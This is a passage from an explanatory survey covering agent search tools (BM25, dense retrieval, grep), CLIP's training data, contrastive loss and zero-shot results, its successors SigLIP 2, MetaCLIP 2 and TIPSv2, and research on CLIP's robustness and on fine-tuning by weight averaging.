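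Wikum and colleagues measured how far search in real collections could improve with better query embeddings. They kept the document embeddings fixed and, for each query, used the known relevant documents to calculate the best query embedding they could find. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while trained query encoders rarely exceeded 50%. The comparison favors the calculated embeddings, because each was fitted to known answers, whereas an encoder has to work from the words of the query. Wikum and colleagues also constructed a task that a small network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of training methods could not learn in any reasonable time, so some of the gap may be permanent.

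The LIMIT results support keeping several embeddings per text. After fine-tuning, a ColBERT-style model found 99.8% of the right people for new LIMIT queries, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, although both had learned the training queries perfectly. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Garg and Shiragur (2026) proved that for some families of queries and documents, a single embedding must be exponentially large to rank everything correctly, while a set of embeddings can stay small. On their benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning substantially improved multi-embedding models but barely helped single-embedding ones.

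### Search by AI agents

An AI agent can search many times and reword its query after reading the results, for example by trying "spectacles" when "glasses" finds nothing. This might remove the main reason for using dense retrieval.

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with about 100,000 documents. Earlier agents using GPT-5 had answered 58.3% correctly with BM25 and 73.0% with a dense retriever built on Qwen3. Hsu and colleagues' agent, also using GPT-5, reached 74.6% with BM25 alone. It could browse up to 1,000 results per search, while the earlier agents received five.

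Hsu and colleagues had also retuned BM25 for long documents, raising k₁ from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1. In a document of average length, four occurrences of a word now count 3.6 times as much as one, instead of 1.6 times. On 100 questions with GPT-5.4, the retuning raised accuracy from 64% to 82%, although it used questions from the benchmark. The result shows that the old BM25 scores were too low. It doesn't show whether dense retrieval would have helped, because Hsu and colleagues did not try a dense retriever in their agent.

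*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared dense retrieval with grep, a tool that finds exact words or patterns, within the same agents, using 116 questions about long conversations. When results went straight into the model's context, grep beat dense retrieval in all ten combinations of agent software and model, by 1.7 to 23.3 points. When results went into a file that the agent had to open, dense retrieval won in five of the ten. The evidence for grep is also weaker than it looks, because in half the combinations the agent started with 15 results from dense retrieval, even when it could then search only with grep.

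Embedding quality still matters when an agent runs the search, but less than in a single search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) found that using an agent narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger embedding models by 57% on average.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, looked at program code, where the task is to find the files that a described change will affect. On one set of queries, dense retrieval led BM25 by 12.1 points of nDCG@10 when both searched short pieces of files, and by only 3.4 when BM25 searched whole files. They then had a language model guess which names the code might contain and added them to the query. These are the scores on 539 queries that they had set aside for a final test:

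| Method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 | 43.2 |
| Dense retrieval | 53.3 |
| BM25 with guessed names | 53.4 |
| Dense retrieval and BM25 combined | 55.1 |
| Dense retrieval and BM25 with guessed names combined | 57.8 |

The two methods succeed on different queries. Xue and colleagues built roughly 30 rules for choosing between them, but none reliably predicted which would do better, so combining the two methods' rankings worked best. On 96 tasks, the share in which a coding agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points depending on the search tool. In a smaller test with different language models, that share ranged from 3% to 30%.

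## CLIP in 2021 and image search by text

Before CLIP, most image classifiers chose from a fixed list of classes. The standard ImageNet list has 1,000, and adding another meant labelling photographs of it and training again. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, so that a user could define a new class by describing it. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy in a zero-shot test on ImageNet, compared with 11.5% for Visual N-Grams, an earlier system of this kind, although CLIP also had far more data and computing power.

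### Collecting 400 million pairs

The existing collections of captioned images were too small. MS-COCO and Visual Genome had about 100,000 training photographs each. YFCC100M had 100 million, but many of its titles were automatically generated file names and many of its descriptions listed camera settings. Only 15 million of its photographs had a usable English title or description.

The CLIP team drew up 500,000 search queries. They took every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, then added pairs of words that often go together, the titles of popular articles and the entries in WordNet, a database of word meanings. They searched for images whose accompanying text contained one of these queries and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs per query.

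The cap stops common subjects from crowding out rare ones. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta's researchers reconstructed the procedure. If a query has more matches than the cap, a program keeps each match with a probability equal to the cap divided by the number of matches. It keeps about 1% of the matches for a query with 2 million, and all of them for a query with 5,000.

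The new collection's main advantage seems to have been its size. Radford and colleagues trained one small model on the usable part of YFCC100M and another on an equally large sample of their own data. Average zero-shot accuracy was 29.6% for the first and 30.0% for the second, but results on individual tasks differed much more. The YFCC100M model was better at identifying flower species (48.6% against 21.7%), probably because photographers post many pictures of flowers, and worse at identifying car models (3.8% against 10.9%).

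### The two encoders

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. For the image encoder, the team tried five ResNets, which are convolutional networks, and three sizes of vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The best version of CLIP cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The vision transformers needed about a third as much computation as the ResNets for the same performance.

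The text encoder is a GPT-2-style transformer with one-way attention and 12 layers. It accepts up to 76 tokens, and the final embedding of the last token represents the whole text. A learned matrix then converts each encoder's output into an embedding in a shared space, and both embeddings are scaled to length 1. Their dot product is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1.

Both encoders started from random weights. The largest vision transformer trained for 12 days on 256 GPUs, making 32 passes over the data.

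### Why CLIP does not predict captions

The team's first model predicted captions one token at a time. Its text transformer used twice as much computation as its image encoder, yet the model learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the caption as a bag of words.

Both models had to predict the exact words accompanying an image, which often cannot be determined from the image alone. A photograph of a ferry might come with "ferry to Mull" or with "finally on our way!". In the contrastive task, the model only has to pick which text in the batch belongs to the image. Switching the bag-of-words model to this task made it learn another four times faster, or about twelve times faster than the original caption model.

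This experiment measured how quickly models learned to classify ImageNet without labels, so it does not show that a model learns little about images from predicting captions. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) note in *SigLIP 2* that caption prediction alone can produce image representations competitive with those from contrastive training, and they use it as an extra task in their own model.

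### The loss in both directions

CLIP trains on batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Its loss averages two contrastive losses, one for picking the caption that belongs to each image and one for picking the image that belongs to each caption:

loss = ½ (A + B)

A = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln ( exp(k cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k cᵢⱼ) ), from images to captions

B = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln ( exp(k cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k cⱼᵢ) ), from captions to images

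Here cᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, and k is 1 divided by a number called the temperature. The temperature starts at 0.07, which makes k about 14.3, and training adjusts it along with the weights. The team capped k at 100 because larger values made training unstable.

Without k, the model could never give the right caption a high probability. Suppose an image has the highest possible similarity, 1, with its own caption and the lowest possible, −1, with the other 32,767. The probability of the right caption would be only e / (e + 32,767/e), or 0.02%, without k (equivalent to k = 1), but practically 100% with k = 14.3.

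The following example has three pairs and k = 10. The scores are the cosine similarities multiplied by k:

| Image | "Ferry leaving harbour" | "Lighthouse at dusk" | "Our summer holiday" | Probability of true caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Lighthouse | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Beach | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Probability of true image | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.58 | |

The row penalties are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.24 nats, so A is 0.19. The column penalties are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.55, so B is 0.25, and the loss is 0.22. The holiday caption would suit any of the three photographs. This adds little to the row penalties, but the caption's column penalty of 0.55 makes up most of B, so training in both directions pushes the model harder to separate this caption from the wrong images.

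A real batch has over a billion combinations of image and caption. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of ln 32,768, or 10.4 nats.

### Turning class names into a classifier

CLIP can classify images for a new task without any further training:

1. Write a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle."
2. Run each text through the text encoder and store the embeddings.
3. Run the image through the image encoder.
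4. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiply by k, and apply softmax.
5. Choose the class with the highest probability.

With k = 100, similarities of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 become probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2%, so a small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability. The stored text embeddings work like the weights of an ordinary linear classifier, but they come from descriptions instead of labelled images.

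The wording of the texts affects accuracy. A "boxer" may be a dog or an athlete, and ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Captions are also rarely single words. Putting "A photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such phrases, including "A photo of a big" and "A photo of a small", added another 3.5 points. Adding "a type of pet" helped with photographs of pets.

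### Zero-shot results

CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. The correct class was among CLIP's top five predictions for 95% of images.

Radford and colleagues then compared zero-shot CLIP on 27 datasets with linear classifiers, each trained on the frozen features of a ResNet-50 using all the labels in one dataset. CLIP did better on 16. It led by more than 20 points on car models and on dishes of food. It also led by 14.5 points on human actions in one set of videos, and they suspect this is because captions contain more verbs than ImageNet's labels, which are all nouns.

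CLIP lost by more than 10 points on flower species and aircraft models. It also did poorly at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue, recognising German traffic signs, counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car. Obscure tasks can't explain all of these failures, because most people can count objects and recognise traffic signs without special training.

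ResNet-50 was already an old model in 2021, so beating it is a modest standard. A stricter comparison keeps CLIP's own image encoder frozen and trains a linear classifier on its features:

| Task | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP features with a trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| Human actions in video (UCF101) | 80.3 | 92.0 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 88.4 | 99.2 |
| Film reviews shown as images of text (SST-2) | 67.9 | 80.5 |
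| Hateful memes | 63.3 | 77.3 |

(Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for memes, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For video, zero-shot CLIP used every frame and the trained classifier only one.)

On most datasets, zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points lower than a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings. The embeddings therefore contained information that matching images to class names did not fully use. On digits, even a linear classifier on the raw pixels beat zero-shot CLIP, with 92.5%. The team searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like these digits.

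Describing a class in text can replace labelled examples. On average, zero-shot CLIP matched a classifier trained on the same features with four labelled examples per class. Matching zero-shot CLIP took 16 examples per class on ImageNet, and from less than one to 184 across datasets. A description names the relevant part of the picture, which a single labelled example often leaves unclear.

People learn from examples differently than CLIP does. Five volunteers sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds with 54% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for CLIP. Seeing one example of each breed raised the volunteers' accuracy to 76%. CLIP usually became less accurate when the class names were replaced with a classifier trained on one example per class.

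The tests may have overstated CLIP's accuracy for two reasons. Copies of test images might have been in its training data, but a search of 35 datasets found a median overlap of 2.2%, and the overlap raised accuracy by an estimated 0.6 percentage points at most. A more serious concern is that the team repeatedly checked accuracy on thousands of labelled validation images while developing CLIP, which someone with a truly new task could not do.

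### Is CLIP self-supervised?

Researchers do not agree on what to call this kind of training. Radford and colleagues cite four earlier papers on learning from images paired with text, each of which gives its method a different label: unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised or supervised. Radford and colleagues use the term "natural language supervision".

CLIP can be called self-supervised because nobody labelled the images for its training. A program paired images with captions already on the web, and these pairs provided the right answers in each batch. By this standard CLIP resembles BERT and GPT, whose targets are also words that people wrote for other purposes.

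The argument against calling CLIP self-supervised is that a caption often names what the picture shows, as a label does. Someone who posts a photograph with the words "our boxer at the beach" has in effect labelled a boxer and a beach. Vision researchers often reserve "self-supervised" for methods that learn from images alone, for example by predicting hidden patches. Chuang and colleagues make this distinction, and *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls CLIP weakly supervised.

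CLIP fits the broad definition of self-supervised learning if an image and its caption count together as the data. But people wrote the captions, which affects how to read the results. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet shows that a model can do without labels made for the task, but not that it could learn the names of dog breeds without anyone having named the dogs in its training images. The term "zero-shot" needs a similar qualification, since CLIP may have been trained on thousands of captioned photos of boxers before the test.

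### Searching images by text

Image search works like dense retrieval, with images in place of passages. When a user types "red ferry in fog", the index returns the images whose embeddings are closest to the text's embedding. The images don't need tags or captions. The same index can find images similar to a given image.

Radford and colleagues tested search in both directions on two sets of captioned photographs, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. The table gives the percentage of queries with a right answer in first place or in the top ten:

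| Search | Dataset | CLIP, first place | CLIP, top ten | Best fine-tuned model, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | Flickr30k | 68.7 | 95.2 | 76.7 |
| Text to image | MS-COCO | 37.8 | 72.2 | 57.5 |
| Image to text | Flickr30k | 88.0 | 99.4 | 88.7 |
| Image to text | MS-COCO | 58.4 | 88.1 | 73.5 |

CLIP had not trained on either dataset, but the models in the last column had been fine-tuned for the task. CLIP nearly matched them at finding captions on Flickr30k and was well behind on MS-COCO. Finding captions is also easier than finding photographs, because each photograph has five correct captions and each caption has only one correct photograph. These scores probably understate how useful the search is, since another picture may fit a caption just as well and still count as wrong.

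CLIP's embeddings reflect what an image shows much more than its exact appearance. When the team tried to use an early model to find duplicate images, the embeddings of two different footballs were almost identical, while those of two copies of one picture of fur, resized by different methods, could be quite different. The team had to train a separate model to detect duplicates. CLIP also handles long queries poorly. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) notes that the many attempts to improve CLIP have generally not considered how well it handles longer texts.

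Companies now sell this kind of search as a service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2* describes a model that turns text, images, documents, sound and video into embeddings of 3,072 numbers in one shared space, and gives finding an image from a description as an example use. The model became generally available in April 2026, according to *Building with Gemini Embedding 2* (Löber, Loher and colleagues, 2026).

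One reported use is finding evidence for lawsuits in very large collections of records. Neowin's *Google releases Gemini Embedding 2 AI model with multimodal support* relays Google's account that the model's embeddings found more of the relevant material among millions of records, with fewer false hits, and improved image and video search. The model is not CLIP, and the evidence comes from the company selling it, but the example shows the method applied to a task where keywords help little, because most photographs and videos contain no text to match.

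### SigLIP 2: a different loss and more tasks

SigLIP, which Google researchers published in 2023, replaced CLIP's softmax. In CLIP, the penalty for one pair depends on every other caption in the batch. SigLIP instead asks a yes-or-no question about each combination of image and caption:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln σ( zᵢⱼ (k cᵢⱼ + b) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and b is a learned number that shifts all the scores. With b = −2.5, the beach photograph and its holiday caption from the earlier table score 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which gives a 62% probability of a match. The ferry and the same caption score −0.5, or 38%. Adding other pairs to the batch changes neither probability. According to *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026), this independence from batch size makes training more stable and easier to scale.

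Tschannen and colleagues kept this loss for SigLIP 2 and added other tasks. For most of training, a small decoder attached to the image encoder predicts captions, describes marked regions of the image and locates objects named in the text. In the last fifth of training, the encoder also learns from images alone. It receives a small crop, or an image with half its patches hidden, and learns to reproduce the embeddings that a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the full image. The training data contain 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, but 90% of the pairs come from English pages.

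For models of about 300 million parameters, these are the results of all three:

| Model | ImageNet, zero-shot | MS-COCO, text to image | Finding a described object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 36.5 | 65.2 |
| SigLIP | 80.5 | 51.2 | 67.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 82.5 | 54.7 | 86.0 |

(The last column comes from a small decoder trained on the frozen image encoder. The CLIP version is slightly less accurate than the one that reached 76.2%.)

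SigLIP 2 improved most at locating objects in images, probably because of its extra decoder task. An earlier model trained only on that task, with English text, scored 88.3. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0% on ImageNet without using its training labels, close to the 85.4% that CLIP's features achieved using all of them.

### MetaCLIP 2: the same loss and more languages

Chuang and colleagues stayed as close as possible to CLIP's network and loss while extending its data to more than 300 languages. Each language has its own list of queries, because the same string can mean different things in different languages. "Mit" means "with" in German, but in English it is usually the name of a university. Each language also has its own cap on the number of matches kept per query, set so that rare subjects make up the same share of matches as in English, about 6%. A cap set for English would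 be too high for a language with fewer pages, and common subjects would crowd out the rare ones.

Earlier multilingual models had done worse in English than their English-only counterparts. The researchers tried to prevent this by making each batch 2.3 times as large, so that the model still saw as many English pairs as before:

| Model | Pairs seen in training | ImageNet | Text to image, 36 languages | Image to text, 36 languages |
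|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, multilingual | 40 billion | 80.6 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
| SigLIP 2 | 40 billion | 83.2 | 48.2 | 59.7 |
| MetaCLIP 2, English only | 13 billion | 80.4 | | |
| MetaCLIP 2, all languages | 13 billion | 79.5 | 49.6 | 62.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2, all languages, larger batches | 29 billion | 81.3 | 51.5 | 64.3 |

Adding other languages and using larger batches raised English accuracy by 0.9 points, but only in the larger of two networks. In the smaller network, which was the size of CLIP's largest, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8%. The researchers conclude that other languages help English once the model is big enough. But the successful run also used 2.3 times as much computation as the English-only run, and larger batches supply more wrong answers to learn from. The researchers do not report an English-only run with equally large batches, which would have separated the effect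 of the added languages from these other effects.

The gain may not carry over to other uses either. Many developers now use such encoders to supply images to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks encoders by how well the combined system does on 11 tests. In one set of results, the largest MetaCLIP 2 came twelfth, with an average of 52.6. At the next size down, the older English MetaCLIP scored slightly higher than MetaCLIP 2 (51.2 against 50.9), even though it worked from smaller images.

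### Successors in 2026

TIPSv2, which Cao and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in April 2026, returns to CLIP's softmax loss and adds two losses that need only images. One is a version of the hidden-patch task. Earlier models computed this loss only on hidden patches, which left their representations of visible patches almost unconstrained. TIPSv2 has to match its reference embeddings on every patch, hidden or visible.

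This small change greatly improved the link between individual patches and words. The first TIPS model's score rose from 3.5 to 17.6 on a test in which a model assigns one of 150 class names to each part of an image without training on labelled examples. TIPSv2 also uses three captions for each image: the original web text, a short description written by one AI model and a longer one written by another.

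Cao and colleagues also added the patch losses to an ordinary CLIP model. Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by their nearest labelled neighbours was 73.5% for CLIP alone, 76.6% with the older patch loss and 78.2% with the new one. The older loss also raised the score for text-to-image search on MS-COCO from 33.2% to 37.0%. A model seems to learn partly different things from captions than from images alone, even when the goal is to match images with text.

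*When Does Sharing Work?* (November 2026) extends the method beyond still images. It keeps SigLIP's yes-or-no loss and trains one shared set of weights on images, video and sound.

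## What makes CLIP robust, studied from 2022

Classifiers trained on ImageNet often fail on pictures that people find easy, such as sketches or photographs from odd angles. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP loses far less accuracy on such pictures than standard models with the same ImageNet accuracy. They used seven test sets, and Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list the best CLIP model's accuracy on five of them:

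| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, for comparison | Photographs | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 60.2 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied positions and against varied backgrounds | 70.0 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 77.2 |

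The scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are high partly because these sets have fewer classes. Radford and colleagues therefore compared accuracy on matching classes. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on the seven sets as on ImageNet. CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the seven sets by up to 75%.

### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on the altered sets too, so a model can look robust just because it is more accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure that corrects for this:

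effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the model's ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a plot of standard models' accuracy on the shifted set against their accuracy on ImageNet, with one point per model. The points lie close to a line when each accuracy p is plotted as ln(p/(1 − p)). A new model's effective robustness is its accuracy on the shifted set minus the accuracy expected from that line, in percentage points.

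A standard model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 64% on ImageNetV2. CLIP also has 76% on ImageNet but scores 70% on ImageNetV2, so its effective robustness is about 6 points. A standard model with 84% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2 is more accurate than CLIP on both, but its effective robustness is zero because it lies on the trend line for standard models.

A model can also rise above the line by getting worse on ImageNet, so the 2020 paper requires its plain accuracy on the shifted set to increase too. None of the paper's 204 models made large gains in both measures.

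CLIP has an advantage under distribution shift on these tests, although ImageNet-A exaggerates it. That set consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so it is especially hard for similar networks. Radford and colleagues did not know what caused the advantage.

### Data, language or loss?

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss.

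To isolate the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and the team recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of them. They trained one network on these images with CLIP's loss and another with the class labels. On most shifted test sets, both networks had the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

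Fang and colleagues then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, the usable part of the Flickr collection YFCC100M, are more robust than ImageNet models. The researchers pre-trained a network on these photographs alone, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered copies of the same image. They then labelled 1.7 million of the photographs by searching their titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the network on those. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full collection. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

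The other explanations did not account for CLIP's robustness either. Earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Changing the prompts raised effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as did mixing in random guesses. Image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training images are more varied. Captions help indirectly, since they let developers use varied images without labelling them. The experiments are well controlled but small. The best model trained on the recovered Flickr text reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so captions might still contribute directly to robustness at CLIP's scale.

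Krishna and colleagues found that pre-training on text helps even without outside data, but they tested on familiar kinds of text. For images under distribution shift, the contrastive task seems to add little unless the training data is also more varied.

### Similar images and familiar styles

Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of the data matters. One possible explanation was that CLIP's training data contains images similar to those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-400M, an open collection of web images and captions. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. An openly available CLIP model classified the duplicated sketches with up to 69% accuracy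 and the sketches least similar to anything in LAION-400M with 35% accuracy.

The team then removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured similarity with the embeddings of an existing CLIP model. If the ImageNet training photograph closest to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6 to it, they removed every web image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. After they did this for every sketch, the web collection was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

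They started from 201 million images, including ImageNet's own training set:

| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Near-copies of the test images in CLIP's training data explain only a small part of its advantage. A model trained without similar images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, while a standard model with 68.3% on ImageNet would score about 14%. This gap, called effective robustness, was about 31 points, down from about 36 with those images included.

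A year later, some of the same researchers removed a whole style of image. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics. They set the classifiers to be strict, discarded unclear cases and also removed misplaced images from the test sets. Then they trained CLIP on three collections of 57 million images each:

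| Training data | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, when its training data contained none. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap.

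The two studies are compatible because they removed different images. The collection from the 2023 study still contained more than 11 million renditions after the similar images were removed. If the program removed a sketch of a beagle, the model could still use photographs to learn what beagles look like, and drawings of other things to learn how sketches differ from photographs. So CLIP can recognise a new picture without having trained on a near-copy, but it needs experience with the style. Its high score on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore mostly evidence that it is accurate on new images in a familiar style, and much weaker evidence that it is robust to an unfamiliar one.

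CLIP kept some of its robustness when it trained only on photographs. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, its effective robustness matched that of models trained on unfiltered web images. However, the training photographs may still have resembled the test images, since web photographs presumably include plenty of odd angles and backgrounds.

### How often a concept appears

Training on a subject matters as well as training on a style. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly the names of objects, appeared in five training collections. They counted an image-caption pair only if the caption contained the word for the concept and an image-tagging model found the concept in the picture.

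CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

If b is 10 points, accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in pairs, so a concept with 40% accuracy at 1,000 pairs needs 10,000 to reach 50% and 100,000 to reach 60%. The pattern also held for image search. Removing the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets lowered accuracy overall, but the pattern remained.

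More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on this test than on ImageNet, although the gap narrowed for larger models.

This limits how much pre-training can reduce the need for labels, since a rare class also has few captioned examples. The evidence is mostly correlational, and rare concepts may also be harder to recognise. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks much like several other birds. A controlled test would train CLIP repeatedly with different numbers of examples of the same concept.

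### Misleading backgrounds

The altered versions of ImageNet were designed to test the weaknesses of models trained on ImageNet. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for misleading cues that CLIP itself relies on. They collected wildlife photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested an open CLIP model on each combination of animal and background. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% on grass.

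Their test set, CounterAnimal, keeps the 45 animals for which the background changed this model's accuracy by more than 5 points. For each animal, it pairs an easy background with a hard one:

| Model | Training data | Easy background | Hard background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP used to choose the photographs | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| Larger CLIP | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
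| ResNet-101 | ImageNet labels | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 |
| Larger CLIP | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. But among models with about the same accuracy on easy backgrounds, the difference on hard ones is only about two points. The selection of photographs also puts CLIP at a disadvantage, as the selection in ImageNet-A does for ResNets. The safer conclusion is that CLIP's large advantage on sketches does not extend to shortcuts found in its own training data.

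Larger networks and better-filtered data reduced the drop. More data of the same kind helped little, which makes sense if polar bears usually appear on snow in a larger collection too. Wang and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that CLIP's loss leads the model to use the background when it is strongly linked to the caption.

Background may explain only part of the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animals from their surroundings, and the gaps for two CLIP models stayed at about 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to confusion between similar species and differences in viewpoint and size. An animal on an unusual background may also be further away or facing a different direction.

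### Fine-tuning and averaging weights

CLIP's robustness also depends on how users adapt it after pre-training. The classifier that Radford and colleagues trained on CLIP's frozen features beat zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was slightly less accurate on average under distribution shift. Among the shifted test sets, it did clearly better only on ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), which ranks test images by how strongly they show misleading cues, also found that this kind of training reduced effective robustness.

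Wortsman and colleagues found a larger loss when they fine-tuned all the weights. Their remedy was to average each weight of the fine-tuned model with its value in the original:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

θ₀ denotes the zero-shot weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned weights. With α = 0.5, a weight that was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after it becomes 0.25. The new model is no larger or slower than the old one.

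| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 89.0 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
| Classifier on frozen features | 85.2 | 85.3 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Average of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 89.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 76.9 |

(Wortsman and colleagues ran zero-shot CLIP again, so its scores differ slightly from those in the first table.)

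Fine-tuning CLIP improved its accuracy on data like the training data but reduced it under distribution shift. Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models improved both. The averaged model was still 9.9 points less accurate on the shifted sets than on ImageNet, compared with 17.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.2 for the zero-shot model.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces one that does no better than guessing. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and seems to stay in the same region of low loss, much like the one Hao and colleagues found around BERT. The two models also make different mistakes. In tests that trained only a new final layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow whichever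 model was stronger on those images.

Developers can easily miss the damage fine-tuning does to robustness. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by as much as 8 points. Weight averaging has since spread to language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used it to keep a fine-tuned model's answers to math problems varied without making its first answer less accurate.

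### Newer image-text models

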